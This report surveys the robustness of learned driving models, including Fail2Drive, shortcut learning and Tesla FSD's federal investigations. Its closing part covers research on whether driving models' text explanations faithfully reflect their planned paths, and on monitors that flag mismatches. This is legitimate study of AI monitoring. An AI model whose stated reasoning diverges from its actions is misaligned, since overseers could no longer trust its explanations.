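*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tested driving models in situations less familiar than a new city, using CARLA, a simulator that many driving researchers use. The test has 100 pairs of short routes. Both routes in a pair have the same road and traffic, but one contains something missing from CARLA's standard scenarios, such as a pig crossing the road in place of a pedestrian. The tests were closed-loop, so each model's decisions affected what it faced next.

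Across seven learned models, the unfamiliar element reduced the success rate by an average of 22.8%. The success rate of a program with hand-written rules and exact information from the simulator about every object dropped only from 97.0% to 95.3%. The routes were therefore drivable, but the comparison doesn't show that rules cope better with surprises, because the researchers had extended the program to handle these scenarios.

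The four strongest models did reasonably well when they only had to slow down for something that looked unusual. Their combined score for success and driving quality fell by 7.2% on average. Three of them handled stop signs with stickers or snow as well as clean ones, and the fourth recognised the signs but stopped too far back. These alterations were not computed to mislead a network, so the result is consistent with the commercial cars' resistance to most stickers.

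The models' score fell by 34% when they had to steer around an unfamiliar obstacle, and by 54% when they had to do something rare in their training. When the road was completely blocked, a model called TransFuser++ detected a vehicle in the way but still planned to drive on at full speed. In another scenario, a wall blocked the road, usually with a life-size picture of a road printed on it, and all four models' scores fell from near-perfect to zero. TransFuser++ uses lidar, which measures a wall's shape regardless of what is printed on it, so it had the sensor data it needed to stop.

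Language training did little to prevent failures in Fail2Drive. SimLingo, which can describe its actions in words, scored 98.5 on familiar routes but 19.7 when a group of pedestrians walked along its lane, and it collided in 87% of those runs. Its descriptions often mentioned a car or cyclist that wasn't there. *RoboDriveVLM* had found language-based planners more robust, but it tested them with degraded sensor data, whereas Fail2Drive changed what the car had to do. Gerstenecker and colleagues stress that good simulator results would not be enough to show that a model is robust on real roads.

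### How small errors compound

Models that copy human drivers learn only from situations that human drivers got into. Ross and Bagnell worked out how much this can cost in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Suppose that a model makes T decisions on a trip and that, in situations like those in its training data, it has a probability ε of getting each decision wrong. Each wrong decision costs 1. In the worst case, the first mistake takes the car somewhere unfamiliar, and every later decision is wrong too. A mistake at the first decision then costs T, a mistake at the second costs T − 1, and so on. The expected extra cost is at most

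ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1) / 2

which is never more than εT², the simpler form in which researchers usually quote the bound.

At ten decisions a second, a minute of driving involves T = 600 decisions. If the model makes one mistake in 10,000 decisions, ε = 0.0001 and εT² = 36, though the exact sum is about 18. If each mistake led to no others, the total would be only εT = 0.06. Doubling the length of the trip doubles εT to 0.12 but quadruples εT² to 144.

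Engineers can get closer to the smaller figure by correcting the model on its own mistakes. They let it drive, record where it ends up, ask an expert what it should have done there, and add the answers to the training data. Ross and Bagnell later developed this method with Geoffrey Gordon. ε is then the error rate in the situations the model gets into, and the extra cost grows roughly as εT, provided that a good driver could recover quickly from each mistake, which may not be possible just before a collision. If recovery takes 20 decisions, or two seconds, the figure for the one-minute trip rises from 0.06 to about 1.2.

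These are worst-case bounds, so the actual extra cost may be lower. A car that drifts ten centimetres towards the kerb can usually steer back, because recordings of human drivers contain many such small corrections. The bounds are more relevant to larger errors, such as entering a junction in the wrong lane, because skilled drivers seldom make them and so seldom demonstrate how to correct them.

Letting a half-trained model make such errors on public roads would be dangerous, so developers create them artificially. Guan and colleagues cite ChauffeurNet, whose developers altered recorded drives so that the model also learned from situations it had to recover from. Other developers train models in closed-loop simulation, often by reinforcement learning. The model tries actions and receives a numerical reward for good results, such as making progress without a collision. Guan and colleagues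 consider reinforcement learning most useful as an addition to copying, because it can teach a model to interact with other traffic and recover from its own errors.

*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) gives evidence that rewards can help. The researchers adapted a model from Singapore to Boston and Pittsburgh using a single reward function and no demonstrations by drivers in either city. The adapted versions did much better than the original in both places. Because a model can earn rewards by driving in ways that no human would, the paper also measures how realistic the driving is.

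Results on a physical car have been less consistent. *To Route or to Adapt?* reports two runs on a test course using a planner with an add-on trained with rewards. On the first run, the car finished, and its rate of uncomfortable driving was 47.7% by the paper's measure, compared with 37.7% for a human driver. On the second, it crept forward for 72 metres at less than 1 km/h and then stopped.

### Cues that accompany braking

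A model can also copy human drivers accurately for the wrong reasons. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine called this causal confusion in a 2019 paper, and illustrated it with a model trained on camera footage that shows the dashboard as well as the road. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A model that learns to brake when the light is on will match the recorded driving almost perfectly, without learning anything about pedestrians. When the model drives, the light comes on only after it has braked, so it has no cue to start braking. Covering the dashboard would make the model drive better, even though it would have less information.

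A driving model can also learn the shortcut of continuing the car's present motion. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019), Codevilla and colleagues described how this can affect a stationary car. A model that receives the car's speed as an input can learn to stay still when the speed is zero, and may then fail to move off when the light turns green.

Such shortcuts can produce excellent scores in open-loop tests. *DriveSafer* (Sural and Rajkumar, 2026) points to two simple networks that matched human paths better than the leading models of the time on a popular benchmark, even though they received no camera or lidar data. A newer benchmark, NAVSIM, also checks for collisions and for leaving the road. On NAVSIM, a network that received only data on the car's own motion scored 65.6, while DiffusionDrive, a leading planner, scored 88.1. The blind network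 did clearly worse on this better test, but 65.6 is still a high score for a model that can't detect other cars.

Fail2Drive shows that some models rely on shortcuts in closed-loop driving. In CARLA's standard scenarios, roadworks come with a warning sign and a row of cones. When the researchers removed the main sign, TransFuser++'s score fell from 33 to zero. PlanT 2.0, a planner that receives the exact position of every object from the simulator, fell from 100 to zero when they removed the cones and left the large warning sign. It still received the obstacle's position, but had apparently learned to change lanes in response to cones. PlanT also swerved around a mailbox on the centre line that wasn't in its way, and Gerstenecker and colleagues suggest that the mailbox's position resembled a traffic cone's.

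Collecting more of the same data doesn't fix causal confusion, because more recordings with the dashboard in view would contain the same link between the light and the brakes. The data has to include scenes where the cue or the cause appears without the other, such as roadworks without cones, and some developers generate artificial scenes for this purpose. De Haan and colleagues instead trained a model that could rely on different sets of cues, then used a small amount of expert advice or trial driving to find out which set worked. Codevilla and colleagues trained their network to estimate the car's speed from the images as well as to drive, which encouraged it to use what the camera showed.

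Developers can also penalise dangerous paths directly, so that a model can't get a full score merely by resembling a human driver. Sural and Rajkumar trained DiffusionDrive with added penalties for leaving the road, coming too close to other road users and moving abruptly. When the model was in use, a further program generated slight variations of its preferred path and picked the safest. Out of 12,146 NAVSIM scenes, the number in which the planner hit something, left the road or went clearly the wrong way fell from 653 to 340. Most of the improvement came from staying on the road, where failures fell from 448 to 154. The program checked this against a map and assumed that the car's position was known to within a fraction of a lane. The score for avoiding collisions rose only from 98.2 to 98.3.

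## Tesla's Full Self-Driving and its federal investigations

Most of the researchers in these experiments could change a model's input, rerun the model and inspect the result. Nobody outside Tesla can do that with Full Self-Driving (FSD). FSD had 1.7 million paying customers by December 2026, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for* (2026). Tesla sells it as a Level 2 system, so the driver has to watch the road and remains responsible. Tesla also runs a much smaller robotaxi service. Outsiders know FSD from Tesla's statements, drivers' complaints and videos, crash reports, and documents from NHTSA, which has opened several investigations into it.

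### Cameras and a single network

FSD relies on cameras alone. Tesla began dropping radar from its cars in mid-2021 and has never sold a car with lidar. Elon Musk, its chief executive, argues that people drive with their eyes and that software has to guess which sensor to trust when two disagree. Cameras are also cheap. However, a camera measures only brightness, so the software has to infer distance. If low sun or fog washes out the image, the car has no other kind of sensor that could detect a stopped vehicle, and extra cameras add little because fog affects them all. Dagens PS's *Teslas robottaxi under lupp* reports that Musk has conceded that the cameras struggle to pick out small animals on dark roads.

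Until 2024, FSD used neural networks for perception and a large body of hand-written code to help choose a path through city streets. In the release notes for version 12, Tesla said that a single end-to-end network trained on millions of video clips had replaced more than 300,000 lines of that code. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, said in 2025 that Tesla chose this approach because some decisions, such as whether to drive through a large puddle or move briefly into an empty oncoming lane, are easy for a person to judge but hard to write as rules. He added that the network need not be a black box, because engineers can have it produce readable intermediate outputs, such as a three-dimensional map of occupied space or an explanation in words, and use them for debugging.

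Drivers see a version of this on the car's screen. In version 15, which Tesla began releasing in November 2026, a single picture generated by the driving model replaced the separate signals that the display used to show, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026). The picture may well help a driver notice that the car is about to turn the wrong way. It is weaker evidence of why the car acts as it does, because a network can describe a scene correctly and still plan badly, as TransFuser++ did in the Fail2Drive experiments.

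### Noticing that the cameras are impaired

When Tesla dropped radar, it added what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system. This software is meant to detect when the cameras no longer show the road clearly and to warn the driver. This is difficult because the software must judge the images from the images alone. Dirt on a lens is easier to detect because the smudge stays still while the scene moves, but fog that hides the car in front can produce an image much like that of an empty grey road.

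In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation of 2,410,002 Teslas after four crashes in poor visibility. By March 2026 it had counted nine such crashes, in which one person died and one was injured. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that closed this first stage, says that in the crashes it reviewed, FSD either failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers to NHTSA revealed more, similar crashes, and in each of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

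An alert that late leaves the driver too little time to stop. Suppose a car is travelling through fog at 27 metres per second (60 mph) towards a stopped vehicle. A driver who takes two seconds to react covers 54 metres before braking, and then another 52 metres while braking hard at 7 m/s². The alert therefore has to come when the vehicle is at least 106 metres away, about four seconds before the car would reach it. In thick fog the driver may not be able to see that far either, so the software would have to base its alert on the poor visibility, before it or the driver has detected an obstacle.

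Tesla began work on an improved version on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash itself. Tesla concluded that the update, if installed, might have affected only three of the nine crashes. In April 2025 Tesla also announced a technique it calls direct photon counting, which it said eliminates the effect of glare. Musk has described this as giving the network the sensor's raw readings instead of a processed image. Raw readings could recover detail that processing discards, but not detail lost because the sun has driven a pixel to its maximum or fog has scattered the light before it reaches the lens.

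NHTSA moved the case to its second stage, an engineering analysis, on 18 March 2026. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, and its opening summary adds six more recent incidents for review. The agency still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

NHTSA asked more pointed questions in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July. The agency said that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the cameras were impaired, or that they themselves were responsible for stepping in. It asked why a 2024 update had changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. It also requested everything connected with an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. NHTSA has not published the document, which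 may be about an older system or, despite its title, argue against radar.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. A timeline in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) runs to that autumn and lists no recall or closure in the case.

Nobody outside Tesla knows how many miles the three million cars drove in fog or glare with FSD switched on, so the small number of crashes, nine, does not establish a low crash rate in those conditions. The count is also probably too low. Tesla told investigators that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. Separately, NHTSA (2025) opened an audit of crash reports that Tesla had submitted late. Tesla blamed the delays on a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

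### Unexpected braking

The camera-only system has also produced the opposite error. In February 2022, NHTSA began investigating complaints that 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y cars braked for no reason. It eventually gathered about 25,900 unique reports from a population of 695,000 vehicles. The cars typically slowed by 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, often on a fast, sunny road with shadows across it and nothing ahead in the lane. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking.

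NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) closed the case on 29 June 2026. The agency had found no collisions, and after software updates in early 2022, reports had fallen to 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. It judged the danger low but said that closing the case did not mean there was no defect. Some of Tesla's data matched the timing of the switch from radar to cameras, so the switch plausibly contributed. However, radar also produces false alarms, for example from metal signs and bridges, and complaints also rose whenever the problem was in the news.

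The public figures don't show whether Tesla's fix also made the cars miss more real hazards, the trade-off that Uber faced. In its July letter, NHTSA asked Tesla to list each change since April 2023 that reduced false braking in poor visibility, along with any increase in missed detections.

### Red lights and wrong lanes

In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by Teslas using FSD, covering 2,882,566 vehicles. It started with 58 reports, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people and killed no one. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) describes two common patterns, in which the car either enters a junction against a red light or moves into an oncoming lane. Six of the red-light cases ended in a collision with other traffic. Other drivers reported that FSD went straight from a turn-only lane. By December the agency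 had 62 complaints, up from 44.

Some of the cars had stopped properly at the red light and then set off again. This error is hard to supervise because a driver waiting at a red light has good reason to relax. A car pulling away at a gentle 2 m/s² travels 4 metres in the first two seconds and 9 metres in the first three, which can put it in the path of crossing traffic before the driver brakes. NHTSA is therefore investigating whether FSD's sudden manoeuvres leave drivers enough time to supervise it.

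NHTSA has extended the case to railway crossings. Bloomberg Government's *NHTSA Raises Issue of Tesla FSD Failing at Rail Crossings* (2025) cites an NBC News report in which six FSD drivers, four of whom had video, described problems at crossings.

This case has moved slowly. According to Tesla's explanation in NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026), the company was searching its records for words that a person might use to describe a traffic violation. In mid-January 2026, its staff still had 8,313 results to read, at about 300 a day. Tesla then expected to analyse relevant incidents at a rate of ten a week. Even if only one result in twenty were relevant, the analysis alone would take more than nine months. Tesla apparently has no quick way to search its cars' logs for every red light they ran. Digital Trends' timeline lists no outcome for this case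 either.

### Finding a defect and checking a fix

After the Tempe crash, investigators could trace Uber's failure to its rule about changed labels, and an engineer could check the rewritten code. With an end-to-end network, there may be no such rule. Suppose FSD stops at a red light and then drives on. It may have misread the colour, read the signal for another lane, or relied on old map data. It may also have learned to set off when the cars beside it do, which usually works and is the kind of shortcut that De Haan and colleagues described. To try to separate these explanations, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asks for a timeline of every crash, starting 30 seconds before the violation, with the signal state that FSD detected, whether this conflicted with the map, the manoeuvre it planned, and what it displayed to the driver.

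Such a timeline can rule out explanations. If the log shows "green" for a red light, perception failed. If it shows "red" and the car went anyway, the fault lies somewhere between that output and the car's path. The millions of weights in between aren't labelled by purpose, and interpreting them is a research field in itself.

A fix is just as hard to check. Several of the red-light failures happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understands that Tesla has since dealt with the problem there, but doesn't say how. Correcting a map entry would do nothing for similar junctions elsewhere. Retraining the network might help at those junctions, but it could also make the car drive worse in places where it had been driving well. Engineers call this a regression, and NHTSA has asked Tesla to define the term because it appears so often in the company's internal documents on camera impairment.

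Road testing is a slow way to check whether a rare failure has been fixed. If software wrongly enters a junction at one red light in 10,000, a new version with no improvement would still have a 37% chance of handling 10,000 red lights without a mistake.

### The driver as the safeguard

Tesla's answer to all these failures is that the driver must be ready to take over. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from Autopilot, the company's older and simpler system. In August 2021 NHTSA began investigating Autopilot after 11 crashes at emergency scenes, where cars drove into areas marked by flashing lights, flares or cones. When it closed that investigation in April 2024, it identified 59 crashes in which the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds before impact. In 19 of them it had been visible for ten seconds or more, far longer than an attentive driver would usually need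 to react.

In December 2023, before the investigation ended, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars because Autopilot's controls did not do enough to prevent misuse. The company disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but carried out the recall. An update made the alerts more prominent, added checks on the driver and let the car suspend Autosteer, Autopilot's steering feature, for people who repeatedly ignored the road. Within months NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate, citing its own tests and crashes in updated cars. Digital Trends points out that a high completion rate for such a recall shows only that the cars received the update, not that it worked.

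Zhang, de Winter and colleagues pooled 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (2019). They found that drivers took over from automation more slowly when they were holding a device or looking at another task, and faster when a warning came as a sound or vibration than when it was only visual or absent. This suggests that removing the chime from the "FSD Degraded" alert made takeovers slower, unless the chime had sounded so often that drivers had learned to ignore it. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its reasons and any studies behind them.

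Since 2024 FSD has relied mainly on a cabin camera to check that the driver is watching. According to Tesla's manual, this monitoring doesn't work when something covers the camera, the light is poor, or sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. Version 15 works with more hats and sunglasses, but it is less strict in the faster driving profiles, where the car travels farthest if the driver is late to take over.

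Tesla's publicity has conflicted with its manual. In the July letter, NHTSA listed 15 public statements and asked whether they match what the system can do. One Tesla post claimed that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions." When a user asked Musk in December 2025 whether he could text while using FSD, Musk answered that it depended on the surrounding traffic. A footnote on Tesla's website does state that drivers must supervise.

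Better software doesn't remove the problem of complacency. Suppose a driver covers 13,000 miles a year with FSD and has to prevent a serious error every 1,000 miles, or about once a month, and that she misses 2% of them. If an update makes these errors 25 times rarer, she will meet one about every two years, and she will probably be watching less closely by then. If she now misses 20%, her crash rate falls by a factor of 2.5 rather than 25. She is still safer than before, but the smaller gain is a reason to distrust forecasts based on the software alone.

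Tesla claims a 25-fold improvement for version 15. Its announcement applies the figure to the handling of safety-critical cases, while its release notes apply it to the rate of critical interventions, which depends partly on when drivers choose to step in. Sözcü's *Tesla yeni yazılımını tanıttı* notes that the company has not explained the calculation.

Individual crashes seldom settle whether the driver or the software was to blame. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on, but investigators had not confirmed that it was on. In a separate fatal crash, federal investigators found that the driver had overridden FSD (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*).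 Because a driver's intervention can either correct the software's mistake or introduce a new one, investigators need the car's data to determine what happened.

### Tesla's crash figures

In late 2025 Tesla's website claimed about 5 million miles per major collision with FSD switched on, against roughly 700,000 for the average American driver. The two groups in this sevenfold difference differ in much more than FSD. The average American car is over a decade old, while Teslas are mostly newer and have automatic emergency braking. A fairer comparison is with Teslas driven manually with such features on. By Tesla's own figures, these cars also travel many more miles per major collision than the national average, so the gap between them and cars using FSD is smaller.

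Drivers also choose when to use FSD. Suppose that people and software are equally safe, with one crash every 2 million miles in easy conditions and one every 500,000 in hard ones. If 90% of FSD's miles are easy but only 60% of ordinary miles are, FSD will average about 1.5 million miles per crash and ordinary driving about 0.9 million. The software would appear to go about 70% farther between crashes despite being no safer. When a driver switches FSD off as fog closes in, the risky miles that follow count as ordinary driving, as does any crash well after the switch.

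Above all, the figures measure the software together with the person watching it. They can support a claim that supervised FSD is safe to use, which may well be true, but they can't show how the car would drive alone. Tesla has made a much broader claim in a post that NHTSA is questioning. The company wrote that its fleet drives half a million miles every three and a half minutes, which means that FSD can react safely to any strange scenario, however rare. A fleet that large will certainly record rare scenes, but a network trained on them may not respond correctly to the next one, and the models in Fail2Drive often did not.

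To calculate a proper crash rate, outsiders would need a complete count of crashes and the miles driven in each mode under comparable conditions. NHTSA has requested monthly mileage by mode, but Tesla may ask the agency to keep commercially sensitive answers confidential.

### Removing the supervisor

Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front seat. The employee had to intervene at a railway crossing at least once that summer, according to a test rider's account relayed by Bloomberg Government. Without an employee to take over, an error that they would have corrected can become a crash. There is also no one to respond to an alert about impaired cameras, so the software must recognise in time that it needs to slow down or stop, and do so safely by itself.

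Tesla treats driverless operation as harder than supervised driving. Musk admitted in April 2026 that cars with the older Hardware 3 computer would never run FSD unsupervised, though many of their owners had paid for FSD in advance. However, version 15 uses the same vision encoder, the part of the network that first processes the camera images, for both FSD and the robotaxis, so improvements and weaknesses can pass between them.

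On 3 September 2026 Tesla began carrying paying passengers in Austin in the Cybercab, a two-seater without a permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. NHTSA opened an audit dated the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. Far fewer were on the road the next morning, when Tesla had 45 Cybercabs among 420 autonomous vehicles registered in Texas, according to the Turkish news report *NHTSA, Tesla'nın Cybercab'leri için soruşturma başlattı*.

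The audit covers Tesla's certification of the Cybercab, not how it drives, and a car that met every federal safety standard could still run a red light. American carmakers certify their own vehicles against these standards, many of which assume a human driver. A company can apply to exempt up to 2,500 non-compliant vehicles a year, as Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox did, but Tesla certified that the Cybercab complies. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) says the agency will examine how far that certification depended on Tesla deciding that certain standards don't apply. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, sees no reasonable reading under which the car complies, according to Outlook Business' *No Steering Wheel, No Mirrors*. But Protos' *Tesla drops 6% as Cybercab faces federal audit* (2026) stresses that the audit is not an accusation.

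NHTSA is considering a separate petition, filed in September 2026, which alleges that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones. The petition is based on three social media videos, and the agency has counted four incidents, none of them a crash, according to UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools* (2026). The agency has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to open a formal investigation.

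## Attempts to see inside end-to-end driving models

If the timelines that NHTSA requested from Tesla show that FSD registered a red light and set off anyway, an investigator still has to find out why. If the car in the next lane moved first, the investigator would want to know whether FSD would have waited had that car not moved. An engineer would also want to know whether FSD will do the same at other junctions.

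Both are asking about causes, and the usual way to establish a cause is to change one thing and see whether the action changes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a long treatment of deep learning theory, defines a mechanistic explanation as one that identifies internal variables and causal pathways, predicts behaviour on new examples, and makes claims that such interventions can test.

### Heat maps

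A heat map colours the parts of a camera image that most affected a network's output. To make one, researchers can cover a small patch with grey, run the network again, record how much the output changes, and repeat for every patch. If covering a cyclist cuts the planned braking from 3 m/s² to 0.5 m/s², the cyclist's patch gets a bright colour. A faster method calculates how much a tiny change in each pixel's brightness would alter the output.

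In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car* (2017), Bojarski and colleagues used PilotNet's internal activations to map the image regions that influenced its steering. To test the map, they shifted only the highlighted regions sideways, and the steering angle changed almost as much as when they shifted the whole image. Shifting only the background had much less effect, so the highlighted regions did contain pixels that controlled the steering.

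Even an accurate map shows only which part of the image influenced the network, not which feature of that part mattered. In Koopman's example of engineers in orange shirts, the map would be bright over the engineers whether the network had learned to detect limbs or the colour orange. Similarly, a bright patch over a traffic light doesn't show whether the network treated the light as red or green.

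A map can also miss a cause. Suppose a network sets its braking to min(1, torso + legs), where each term measures the evidence for that body part from 0 to 1. For a pedestrian in full view, both terms are 1 and the car brakes fully. Covering only the legs or only the torso still leaves a sum of 1, so the braking doesn't change and the map is blank over the pedestrian, even though the pedestrian is the reason the car brakes.

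Some saliency methods produce convincing maps that depend little on what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) replaced networks' trained weights with random numbers and found that some popular methods still produced much the same maps. Those maps mostly traced the edges in the image.

### Auxiliary outputs

Engineers can attach extra output layers to a driving network and train them to detect objects, map occupied space or predict the paths of other road users. Tesla uses these kinds of outputs for debugging. Whether they reveal the cause of an action depends on how the network is wired.

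In some models, the planner receives the list of detected objects. An engineer can delete a cyclist from the list, rerun the planner and see whether the path changes. In others, separate branches produce the list and the path from the same internal numbers, so editing the list doesn't affect the path. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* that such outputs help show what a network's internal representations contain, but don't identify which features the planner uses. Their model has an extra layer that outputs a depth map. Training this layer makes the network preserve information about distance, but the planner doesn't receive the map, so even a perfect map wouldn't prove that the planner used distance.

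Auxiliary outputs can still help narrow down the cause of a failure. In the Fail2Drive tests, for example, TransFuser++'s detections showed that perception alone did not explain its failure to stop for a blocked road. A missing detection is weaker evidence, because the model's shared features may encode a cyclist that the auxiliary layer does not output, and that information may still affect the planned path.

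### Explanations in words

Vision-language-action models generate text about the scene as well as a path. *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear trend towards such interpretable "glass-box" systems, but also finds an unresolved conflict between slow reasoning in language and the need to control the vehicle within milliseconds.

Nvidia's Alpamayo is one of the most studied of these models because Nvidia has published its weights. Version 1.5, released in March 2026, has 10 billion parameters. It first uses camera images and the car's recent motion to generate a sentence that gives a manoeuvre and a reason, such as moving left because a bin sticks out into the lane. A decoder then generates a path from the model's internal representations of the images and the sentence. Nvidia calls the sentence a chain of causation and presents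 it as a causally linked explanation, grounded in a driving decision and aligned with what the car does. It trained version 1.5 with reinforcement learning to make the sentence and path agree more closely. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) states that Nvidia has reported internal measurements of this agreement but has not published how it made them.

*Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) notes that some driving models produce a text explanation and a path from the same visual features, because generating long text first would be too slow for driving. The explanations play no part in choosing the path, though learning to explain may make the models drive better.

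In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) call reasoning functional if it improves driving and faithful if it reflects how the model arrived at its action. They compared Alpamayo models before and after reinforcement learning on 200 samples, and an annotator judged whether each explanation fitted the scene. The driving paths often improved even when the explanation stayed the same or got worse.

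### Changing the words

If the text causes the action, replacing the text should change the path. Nguyen and colleagues at Uber AV Labs tested this on an empty road in CARLA by replacing Alpamayo 1.5's text with text about a car that required braking. The model's planned progress over the next two seconds fell by an average of 0.39 metres. When they kept inserting such text as the model drove, it had travelled 20 metres less than usual after about six seconds. Text telling the car to accelerate slightly lengthened its planned path.

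ORION, a research model from another group, behaved very differently, responding to its text but not to the text's meaning. When the researchers took text that ORION had generated before braking and inserted it throughout another run, the planned path shortened by an average of 0.44 metres. The same words shuffled into nonsense shortened it by 0.43 metres, and the word "depicts" repeated in their place shortened it by 0.85 metres.

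Without these interventions, ORION's explanations would have looked better than Alpamayo 1.5's. ORION's text and driving agreed in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the scenario and distance. Alpamayo 1.5's agreement fell as low as 13% on the approach to a stopped car, partly because it slowed early and its text still called for deceleration when its own car was already crawling.

CARLA's artificial images were unfamiliar to Alpamayo, so it probably relied less on its cameras and more on the text. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat their measured effects as upper limits. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, used recordings of real drives instead. They rewrote the stated decision, for example from nudging left to nudging right, and measured how far the planned path moved. They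 then subtracted the movement produced by a paraphrase, to exclude sensitivity to wording. For Alpamayo 1.5, the remaining change averaged 0.64 metres. Blanking the cameras moved the path by 3.28 metres, about five times as much. With ORION and another model, AutoVLA, removing the text or replacing it with filler generally had more effect than changing its meaning.

Manalu and colleagues also edited objects out of the images. The explanations no longer mentioned the missing object, which suggests that they do depend on the scene. But the path didn't always match the new explanation. In one case the explanation changed from a nudge right to a nudge left while the path stayed about the same.

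Another of their results may understate how well Alpamayo's path matches its text. When version 1.5's text specified left or right, its path ended on that side in only 71 of 155 cases, compared with 187 of 202 for AutoVLA on one of its two datasets. The test measured whether the path ended to the left or right of the direction the car was first pointing. On a road that bends right, a car can move left within its lane and still finish well to the right of that direction. AutoVLA's left and right paths ended about 7 metres apart, so its text may have referred mainly to full turns, which are much easier to distinguish.

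In a third experiment, *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) replaced Alpamayo 1.5's text with contradictory explanations and found no change in its path, but tested only one scene. The three results can be reconciled if the text is one of several influences and matters less when the cameras provide strong evidence. An investigator reading Alpamayo's explanation after a crash would therefore not know how much it had influenced the model's path in that case.

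Chembu and colleagues also asked 13 models questions about cause and effect, such as whether the car would have behaved differently without a certain pedestrian. Alpamayo 1.5 answered 37% correctly, compared with 71% for the general-purpose model it is based on and 46% expected from guessing. Training on driving may have damaged its ability to reason about cause and effect, or only its ability to answer in the required format, since the researchers counted unreadable answers as wrong.

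Training may strengthen the link between text and path. Nguyen and colleagues found effects three to five times weaker in R1, an earlier Alpamayo model, than in version 1.5. They credit reinforcement learning for the difference, although version 1.5 also had more data and a stronger underlying model. Foutter and colleagues trained a separate program, Pinocchio, to detect inconsistencies between the scene, the steps of the explanation and the path, and rewarded a driving model for avoiding them. In artificial rare scenes, that model responded 1.6 times as strongly to changes as a leading alternative. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that consistency doesn't prove faithfulness, since a model could write perfectly consistent text and compute its path without using it.

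### Using the words as an alarm

A mismatch between the explanation and the path could still be a useful warning, whether or not the explanation influences the path. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) tested this idea on 150 pairs of explanations and paths from Alpamayo 1.5, run in a simulator that reconstructs real drives. Each path covered the next 6.4 seconds.

They first judged the explanations without looking at the paths. An explanation counted as reliable if its claims about the scene were accurate, the manoeuvre was safe and the reason made sense. Only 100 of the 150 passed. Of the 50 that failed, 43 made a claim that the images didn't support, such as placing a vehicle ahead when it was in the next lane. Reliability depended heavily on the kind of decision:

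| Decision in the explanation | Reliable explanations |
|---|---|
| Keeping the lane | 61 of 75 |
| Following the vehicle ahead | 40 of 52 |
| Looking for a gap | 6 of 13 |
| Changing lanes | 16 of 42 |
| Yielding | 3 of 8 |
| Accelerating to overtake | 3 of 10 |

Explanations were thus least trustworthy for manoeuvres that require a judgement about gaps, lanes or other drivers, where an investigator might most want one.

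In 26 of the 100 pairs with reliable explanations, the path failed to carry out the stated manoeuvre. Yu and colleagues built programs to detect these mismatches. The simplest matched phrases in the text to a fixed list of manoeuvres. A second gave a language model the text and the path's coordinates and asked it to score their agreement from 1 to 5. A third also gave the model the car's position relative to its lane. In one example, the text stated a nudge to the left, but the path ended 6.6 metres to the right of the car's original heading because the lane curved right. Within the lane, the car had moved left as stated, from 0.96 metres right of centre to 0.54 metres left of it.

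The next table shows the results, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 as the language model. The last row is a simple safety rule that does not use the text and raises an alarm if another road user is in the area the car could reach in two seconds.

| Method | Mismatches flagged (of 26) | Matching pairs flagged (of 74) | Unsafe paths flagged (of 9) | Safe paths flagged (of 91) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
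| Fixed list of manoeuvres | 9 | 13 | 2 | 20 |
| Language model, coordinates only | 18 | 15 | 5 | 28 |
| Language model, lane position added | 21 | 4 | 7 | 18 |
| Two-second rule | – | – | 4 | 33 |

Mismatched paths were unsafe more often than matching ones (7 of 26, compared with 2 of 74). However, even the best method raised 18 false alarms for 7 correct ones. Detecting mismatches more accurately would barely help, because 19 of the 26 were harmless and a perfect detector would have raised a false alarm for each.

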